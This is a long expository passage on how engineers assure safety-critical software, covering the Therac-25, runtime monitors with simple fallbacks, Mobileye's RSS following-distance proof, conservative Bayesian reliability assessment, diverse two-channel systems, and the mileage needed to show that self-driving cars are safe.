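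AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either. If the second figure was per treatment, each of the eleven machines would have had to give about 23 million treatments for one such event to be expected among them. AECL's quality assurance manager put the software's testing at 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours had been representative and free of failures, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than about 1 in 900 per hour.

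After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns a few months later, the hospital ruled out the machine partly because of this claim. Nobody had measured any of these rates, so the case is not an argument against measurement, but it shows how much a low hazard rate can reassure people even when no evidence supports it.

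AECL at first corrected the software errors one at a time. After a different software error fatally overdosed another patient at Yakima in January 1987, the FDA decided that these corrections were not enough. In a memo quoted by Leveson and Turner, one official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. AECL then added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a sensor that independently checked the turntable's position. The FDA's Ed Miller still could not say that all the software problems had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences however many remained.

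Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Hardware usually has fewer ways of failing than software, so its failures are easier to protect against. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained, which brings back much of the original problem.

### Boundaries inside software

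When a physical barrier is impractical, designers can restrict what each part of a program can read or change. In a strongly typed programming language, a module cannot write to memory it cannot name. Engineers can therefore show that one module cannot affect another, and ignore the first when they analyse the second. Jackson reports that Amazon apparently kept its billing system strictly separate from features such as product search, so that a fault in the search code could not make Amazon charge a customer the wrong amount.

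Such a boundary is weaker than an interlock because it depends on more components working correctly, including the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the processor, and usually the operating system. It also does not prevent harmful use of permitted access. It would probably not have saved the patients in Tyler, because the parts of the program involved were all allowed to use the data they shared.

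### A runtime monitor with a simple fallback

Sometimes the useful component is too complex to verify, and no boundary can separate it from the danger because its job is to control something dangerous. Designers can still use it if they add a simple component to check it and another to take over. Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they have not:

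1. The fast program works on the list through a verified intermediary, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any.
2. A timer limits how long it may take.
3. If it finishes in time, a checker goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order.
4. If they are, the system returns the list. If they are not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead.

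The output always contains the original items in the right order, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would be true even if a human did the fast sorting.

An aircraft's commands are harder to check, because there is no simple test of whether a steering command is the right one. The Simplex architecture uses an easier test, based on a recovery region that the designers work out in advance. This region is the set of states from which a simple, well-verified controller can always keep the aircraft safe. When the complex controller proposes a command, the monitor calculates the state it would lead to and allows the command if that state is inside the region, even if the command is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. An aircraft that starts inside the region therefore stays safe, however bad the complex controller's commands are.

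According to Sha, this works only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and the simple controller always runs in time and works correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. The Boeing 777 uses a version of this arrangement, with a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha trusts the secondary controller partly because airlines had flown with those laws for more than 25 years, so this structural guarantee also depends on a record of use.

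*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same arrangement in self-driving cars as "Doer/Checker/Fallback". The doer plans the car's movements, the checker examines the plan, and a selector either approves it or switches to a fallback that reduces the risk, for example by stopping the car. The checker can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the only way to find out how often is to count. False alarms are hard to count because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

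The main difficulty for a monitor in a car is perception. Bloomfield and Rushby favour simple monitors around AI components, but they accept that one for a self-driving car may itself need AI to perceive other vehicles. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to catch real dangers, and to intervene only when necessary, and they argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot do all three. In falling snow, for example, a monitor that uses a laser scanner will brake for snowflakes if it reacts to every nearby reflection, but may miss a motorcycle if it ignores scattered reflections. A filter sophisticated enough to separate the two would make the monitor too complex to verify.

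They let the untrusted main controller do the filtering but require it to prove its result. The controller selects laser readings as evidence that the road is clear, and the scanner's digital signature ensures that none are fabricated. The monitor checks that every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings span the lane, and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle above a certain size. The monitor needed 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. In tests on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow, the monitor let the car proceed when the way was clear. When the researchers altered the controller so that it filtered out thin obstacles, the monitor rejected its evidence.

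The experiment shows that the approach is feasible, but not how it would perform on a road. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it could miss a tall, very thin object. The scanner, the brakes and the low-level controls also remain in the trusted base.

### Formal proof

A formal proof gives people better grounds for believing that a mechanism works, because it covers every input that the model allows, though it does not block anything by itself. Airbus, for example, used automatic code analysis to show that the flight control software of its A340 and A380 had no low-level run-time errors, such as the number overflow on Ariane 5.

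The main difficulty has been the amount of work that proofs require. Jackson and colleagues report that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 25 to 30 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. That was before AI models began to write such proofs. A small trusted base greatly reduces the work. Jackson's team proved their own 32-line monitor correct by hand, and used an automatic solver to check that the monitor's tests rule out a large obstacle within the stopping distance.

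### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars that includes a formula for how far to stay behind the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to guarantee that a car would never cause an accident. They did not try to guarantee that it would never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

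To find the safe distance, they consider the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that time. It then brakes, but only as hard as the rule requires. The distance needed is the distance the rear car travels before it stops, minus the distance the front car travels:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

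Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres in half a second at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. So

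d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

or about one and a half seconds of driving.

A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, because each safe period leads to the next. The car may start moving only when the distance is safe. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the car must respond as the formula assumes, and the formula leaves just enough room for that response. The car keeps braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped, it may not start again until the distance is safe. A collision cannot happen at any point in this cycle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a machine-checked proof that no collisions occur in the model.

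The proof holds only if its assumptions do. The table shows the distance the car would need if the assumptions were changed one at a time. A car that kept a distance of 29.35 metres could crash in any of the other cases.

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 29.35 m |
| The front car is travelling at 18 m/s, but the sensors report 20 m/s | 34.1 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 34.35 m |
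| The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps on a wet road | 40.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 44.4 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 54.35 m |

More cautious assumptions make the guarantee stronger but the car less useful. A car that allowed for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values used in the assumptions. The simple version of the proof also holds only if the front car does not reverse, and any version holds only if the software applies the rule correctly.

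The most important assumption is that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. If the sensors miss the car ahead, the software has no distance to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address perception separately, by testing the sensing system on recorded driving data and using independent subsystems to detect each object. The guarantee about the car's decisions therefore depends on a statistical claim about what its sensing system detects. Jackson and colleagues object that a perception system complex enough for driving is unlikely to be verifiable.

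RSS has nevertheless spread beyond Mobileye. Companies that have adopted it include the Chinese company Baidu, which released an open-source version in 2019, and the car-parts supplier Valeo, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapted the rules to automatic braking in cars with human drivers.

RSS was also among the research behind a 2022 industry standard, IEEE 2846, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. The standard covers the assumptions that safety models such as RSS make about other road users. In 2024, IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the standard, issued guidance on how developers should choose and check values for these assumptions, such as the front car's maximum braking, but it warns that following the guidance does not guarantee the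 safety of the overall system. IEEE extended the standard in 2025 to more lane-change scenarios and more types of road user.

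## The case for combining design evidence with testing

Mobileye's following-distance rule relies on a proof for the car's decisions and on test results for its sensors. Both kinds of evidence can also apply to the same part of a system. An engineer who has studied a program's design has some degree of belief that it is fault-free, and tests can then strengthen or destroy that belief.

### How clean tests change a belief

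Suppose the design evidence leaves an assessor 50% sure that a program is fault-free. If it does have a fault, she expects it to fail about once in 10,000 uses. Testers run the program 50,000 times, with cases drawn from its operational profile, and see no failure. A fault-free program was certain to give this result. A faulty one had a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁴)^50,000, or about 0.0067. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what the testers saw:

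belief that the program is fault-free = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.993

She is now about 99% sure. A single failure would have reduced her belief to zero.

As with the reactor software, the same tests would barely change her 50% estimate if she expected a fault to appear only once in a million uses. But a fault that rare does little harm in a short service life. The most damaging fault appears rarely enough to escape the tests but often enough to cause failures in service. The table shows the same calculation for four possible faults, each starting from 50%.

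| A faulty program fails once in | Belief that it is fault-free after 50,000 clean uses | Chance of failure on the next use | Chance of no failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 uses | 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | 99% |
| 39,000 uses | 78% | 1 in 180,000 | 78% |
| 280,000 uses | 54% | 1 in 610,000 | 56% |
| 1 million uses | 51% | 1 in 2.1 million | 69% |

The second row gives the worst case for the next use, and the third gives the worst case for the next million uses. An assessor who doesn't know how often a fault would cause a failure has no grounds for choosing a more favorable row.

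### Keeping only the beliefs an assessor can defend

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few experts can supply that, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the tests have produced few failures or none, the choice of curve strongly affects the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the worst answer consistent with them. If she can defend only the 50%, she must take the answer for the next use from the second row of the table and the answer for the next million uses from the third.

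In an early version of the method, Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Before any testing, the worst case is a 1% chance that the program always fails, which makes the chance of failure on the next use just over 1%. Fifty uses without a failure rule out a program that always fails and reduce the worst-case chance to about 1 in 1,750. Further uses without a failure can never bring that chance below 1 in 2,000, because the expert made no claim about lower rates.

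An assessor can escape this limit by also giving some probability, however small, to the program being fault-free. Enough uses without a failure will then bring the assessor close to certainty. Bishop and colleagues think that experts can defend such a belief more easily than a belief in a tiny failure rate. A simple program with a formal proof may well be fault-free, but it is hard to explain why a program too complex to be fault-free should fail only once in ten million uses.

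### What the method concludes about self-driving cars

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study, which used no prior beliefs, found that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

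Zhao and colleagues add a starting belief. The manufacturer has aimed for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident, before road testing, that it has succeeded. Her confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the two possibilities as hard as possible to tell apart. If c is the starting confidence, h the human death rate per mile and g the manufacturer's goal, the number of miles needed without a death is

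n = ln(19 × (1 − c)/c) / (h − g)

where 19 comes from the odds of 19 to 1 that correspond to 95% confidence. For c = 0.9 the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. For c = 0.1 it is 476 million. However far the car drives, this reasoning can't show that it is safer than the manufacturer's goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

Deaths greatly increase the number of miles required. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a target 20% better than human drivers and a record that includes 43 deaths. RAND's method then requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% starting confidence. By the same conservative formula, a single death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor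 believed only that the death rate was at or below the goal. In the worst case consistent with that belief, a car that meets the goal has the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues consider possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death would be almost conclusive evidence that the car had missed the goal. This matters in practice because Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by September 2025.

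The 2020 paper also considers a new software version, after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million further miles without a death. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because she started out 90% confident that it met a very demanding goal, whereas her belief that the new version is no worse than the old one is weaker evidence.

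The method has since shown how much the required testing can depend on a probability curve chosen for convenience. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) study software that runs only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. They calculate how many demands it must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the answer is 4,602. If they keep only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst within each range, the answer rises to 46,861. The first figure is about nine-tenths lower because it relies on details of the curve that an assessor might be unable to defend.

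### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Design evidence can support a stronger claim if it concerns a separate, simpler system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system depends on about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary is much simpler and works without software. According to Bishop and colleagues, the licensing process in the early 1990s first required the primary system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the secondary system. Regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and analysis of the code, and extensive statistical testing later supported it.

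Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine the two kinds of claim. Channel A is complex and will fail sooner or later. Channel B is simple enough that it may be fault-free, or "possibly perfect" in their words. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
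2. B can fail only if it contains a fault. To be cautious, assume that if it has one, it fails every time A does.
3. The system therefore fails no more often than A fails while B contains a fault.

This gives

probability of system failure ≤ (failure rate of A) × (probability that B is not fault-free)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B has a fault, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

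Multiplying the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B contains a fault requires the two events to be independent. They are independent because whether B contains a fault is settled before any demand arrives and is the same for every demand. If both probabilities are known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The calculation covers only design faults, but engineers can add hardware failures separately.

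The figure of 1 in 100 still has to be justified. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but they concede that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Rushby had earlier ranked the ways a formal proof might mislead an assessor. He worried most that engineers had made mistakes when writing the specification in mathematical form, then about gaps between what they had proved and what the computer runs, and least about flaws in the proof-checking tool. He based this ranking on personal experience, not on counts of failed proofs.

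A second channel also creates a new danger, because it can act when it should not. In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than a monitor was designed to accept as plausible, so the monitor treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset the connection. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers required, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped.

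### Why two measured failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels is valid only if the channels fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, independence would mean that both fail together once in a million. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to reach very low failure rates in this way, by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of the outputs.

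In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, working separately from the same specification for a simple missile-defence task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated inputs. Six programs never failed, and none of the others failed on more than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

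Separate teams can make related mistakes because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each of two channels fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each channel then has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on any given hard demand, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 we would get by multiplying their failure rates. The experiments show that nobody can calculate the benefit of diversity from the two failure rates alone, but Littlewood and Rushby stress that the results do not show diversity to be useless. In this example, the pair still fails a tenth as often as one channel.

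Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem with their sensors. In the paper that introduced the following-distance formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose combining three sensing subsystems, each based on a different technology, by majority vote. They argue that about 10⁵ test examples for each subsystem could then replace about 10⁹ for the whole. They allow for some dependence between the subsystems, but assume that two fail together at no more than a modest multiple of the rate expected if they were independent.

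The assumption that failures are independent is more plausible for sensors than for 27 programs written to one specification. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. However, heavy rain can degrade both, and an oddly shaped load on a lorry may confuse any software that has to classify it. It is difficult to check how strongly the failures are linked. If each of two subsystems fails once in 100,000 examples, multiplication gives a joint rate of 1 in 10 billion. To show that the true rate is no more than ten times this, testers would need about 3 billion examples without a joint failure, by the 3/n rule. Rushby makes the general point that testing cannot measure a joint failure rate low enough to be useful.

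### Faults that both channels share

Littlewood and Rushby's own result is not immune to common causes. In practice, assessors do not know the two probabilities, and their beliefs about one can affect their beliefs about the other. If A fails in testing, for example, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, in which case B is probably wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault makes the system fail every time:

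probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × (failure rate of A) × (probability that B is not fault-free)

With C at 10⁻⁵, the total in the earlier example is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the original figure. If each channel's failure probability were only 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵, and improving either channel further would barely reduce it. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure.

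The fuel system of an Airbus A340 shows how separate safeguards can depend on one mistaken idea. On 8 February 2005, two of the aircraft's engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever was rated "healthiest" sent commands to the pumps. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers' method of judging a computer's health therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning.

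Assessors can avoid estimating C by stating confidence bounds instead. Littlewood and Rushby report a later result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, which gives the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's probability of having a fault is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. This holds however closely her two doubts are linked. But it leaves up to a 15% chance that the claim is false, and doesn't limit how high the failure rate would be in that case.

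### Proving part of a program and sampling the rest

A newer method needs no starting belief about faults. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) divide a program's possible inputs into regions. If an automatic solver can prove that the program always behaves correctly in a region, or always fails there, they record that result. They run random tests only in the remaining regions.

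One example is a small safety monitor that receives a whole number, usually a small one. For any number below 50, it takes a simple path and always reports "safe". One call to the solver proves that the monitor never fails on these numbers, which make up 99.43% of the inputs it receives in use. Any failure must therefore occur on larger numbers, which lead to a condition too complicated for the solver. Even before testing those, the engineers know that the monitor fails on at most 0.57% of inputs.

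Most ordinary random tests of this program would be wasted, because only about one input in 175 reaches the doubtful region. Suppose engineers instead run 1,000 tests inside that region and see no failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate there is below 0.003 with 95% confidence, so the rate for the whole program is below 0.003 × 0.0057, or about 1 in 58,000. Testing the whole program at random would take about 175,000 clean runs to support the same claim.

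In Ray and Thakkar's experiments, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling on programs whose failures were rare and concentrated in a few regions. Their tool handles only programs that always give the same output for the same whole-number inputs, and it needs the operational profile in mathematical form. If large numbers were more common in use than the engineers assumed, the proof about small numbers would still hold, but the 99.43% figure would be wrong.

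### Layered contracts for AI agents

AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, are much harder to analyse in this way. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose to split the problem by the time at which each danger can be checked. Their example is a care robot that a member of staff sends to visit three residents:

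- Before the robot moves, the first layer checks its plan against the instructions and the rules, such as not disturbing residents who are resting.
- The second layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot is approved to work, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The third layer controls the movements themselves, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

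Each layer has a contract: if its assumptions hold, it delivers its result with a stated probability. Bensalem and colleagues call this a guarantee, although it is a statistical claim and does not rule any failure out. The robot is safe only if all three layers succeed. In the worst case their failures never coincide, so the probabilities of failure add up, and

probability that the system is safe ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

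If each of three layers has a 0.99 probability of holding, the probability that all three hold is at least 0.97, whether or not the layers are independent. Assuming independence would raise the figure only slightly, to about 0.9703.

Linked failures make the robot safer, whereas they make a pair of shutdown channels less safe. At Sizewell B, one channel is meant to shut the reactor down if the other fails, so having two doesn't help when both fail together. Each of the robot's layers has its own job, and a failure of any one is enough to make the system unsafe. If all three always failed together, the system would be safe 99% of the time instead of 97%, but extra layers of this kind can't make up for a weak one.

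A figure of 0.97 would still allow three unsafe tasks in every hundred. A guarantee of no more than one in 10,000 would require each layer to fail at most once in about 30,000 tasks. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such rates is an unsolved problem. The same instruction can produce different plans, each step depends on the steps before it, and a new version of the language model requires fresh estimates. Their paper argues for an architecture but does not report a test of one.

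### Holding the argument together

A safety case has to show how different kinds of evidence support one conclusion. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain learned models. In these templates, each main claim is supported by smaller claims, which are supported by evidence. A "side claim" explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the main one. In a case for two shutdown channels, A and B, one claim would give A's failure rate, supported by tests, and another would give the probability that B has a fault, supported by a proof. The side claim would justify multiplying the two figures.

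The templates also have a place for "defeaters", which are recorded reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. For the two channels, a reviewer might object that both read the same sensor, or that the tests left out a kind of emergency. The developers must then answer the objection or lower their confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the arithmetic for combining such doubts as a research topic, and people often simply judge whether the remaining doubt is small enough.

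Besides giving a failure rate, tests can expose a false assumption behind a proof, so Rushby wants engineers to test even fully verified software thoroughly. He regards any failure at that late stage as a reason to question the assurance of the whole system.

### How much the starting belief decides

Critics can object that the results of these calculations depend mostly on the starting belief. Whether they do is easy to check with Zhao and colleagues' formula for self-driving cars.

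| Starting confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no road testing, because she already believes what the tests were supposed to establish. One who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles of it, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would settle which of them is right. Zhao and colleagues, like Bertolino and Strigini, would look to the record of similar systems, but for self-driving cars there are few such systems. Salako and Muhammad accept that the starting beliefs will strongly influence the result where the required failure rate is extremely low.

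Supporters can fairly reply that the conservative method makes the belief explicit, so that others can challenge it, while choosing a curve for convenience leaves it hidden. That is a good reason to prefer the method to other kinds of Bayesian inference, but the 90% still lacks evidence.

The objection is much weaker when testers can run enough cases. In the example with 50,000 clean uses and a possible failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an assessor who began 10% sure that the program was fault-free would end up 94% sure, and one who began 90% sure would end up 99.9% sure. If the possible failure rate is 1 in a million, the same tests leave the first assessor about 10% sure and the second about 90% sure.

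## Whether very low failure rates can be shown before harm occurs

Fifty thousand tests without a failure barely change an assessor's belief about whether a system has a fault that would cause a failure only once in a million uses, and many safety requirements are much stricter than that. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours. They think the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They doubt that anyone could show that a system meets this limit before it has been in service for a long time, largely because of a calculation about failure-free hours.

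### The argument from clean hours

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it. If its failure rate per hour, λ, is constant, it will survive another t hours with probability e^(−λt). The assessor does not know λ, so she has to average over the possible values. If she starts by treating all of them as equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives each value the weight t₀e^(−λt₀) after the clean run, and the average is

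chance of surviving t more hours = ∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero upwards.

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. An even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, and a 90% chance requires nine times as long.

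An assessor who knows something about the design can start with more confidence, but then the testing adds very little. By the same kind of calculation, if she already gives the program an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure lead her to give it an even chance of surviving a million hours.

A developer's record with other products does not provide enough evidence either. If a company's previous n systems all met their targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, and few developers can document that many.

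Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long periods of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this allows stronger claims but makes other doubts more important. The simulated surroundings may be wrong, or the program that judges the outputs may be unable to recognise some failures. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that this program misses the failure that matters, a billion runs with no detected failure will not reduce that doubt. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers have attributed to them. How much an assessor can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

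### Diminishing returns from debugging

When a program fails in testing, developers usually correct the fault and continue testing. One might hope that this lowers the failure rate quickly enough to make long failure-free runs unnecessary. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated average time to the next failure |
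|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault hardly matters to one user, but if 100,000 copies of the program ran continuously, it would cause an error in one of them about every 18 days.

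Corrections can also introduce new faults, so after the last correction, the developers need another long run without failures to show that they have not made the program worse.

Butler and Finelli (1991), working at NASA, also concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing could not feasibly establish such low failure rates. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. In a second calculation, they extrapolated the debugging trends of six experimental programs to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if each program received only one input a minute in use and testers could run it a thousand times faster, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that rate would take between 19 and 66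 years.

### Why redundant software does not escape the problem

Butler and Finelli also examine majority voting among separately written programs. In their example, three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million executions, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same execution. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't.

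To find out whether the versions fail independently, the engineers have to measure how often two of them fail together, and that rate must be tiny if the system is to meet its target. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually failed together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably produce no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent when the system was a thousand times less reliable than they thought.

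Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's, in which joint failures were common enough to count, can show that versions of a program do not fail independently, but no feasible experiment can show that versions are independent enough to achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or stop expecting to confirm the current ones by experiment.

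### The mileage needed to measure deaths

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to road testing, using the American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At the time, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

| What the miles should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
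|---|---|---|
| With 95% confidence, a rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| That a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the 3/n rule. For the second, Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish their cars' safety through test-driving alone before selling them.

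Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost equal the distance in the first row. But that distance has to be driven without a death, and two of Waymo's crashes had already been fatal by September 2025. Waymo had about three serious crashes in total by June 2026, which suggests that two or three were fatal, unless other fatal crashes were among the cases still waiting for a police report.

The Argument estimates that average human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, or about 4.8 over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. At that rate, human drivers would have three or fewer by luck about 29% of the time, so the record does not show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If Waymo's cars were involved in three, the 95% interval for their rate runs from about one-eighth of the human rate to 1.8 times that rate. That is enough to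 reject a rate twice the human one, but not to say whether the cars are better or worse than average.

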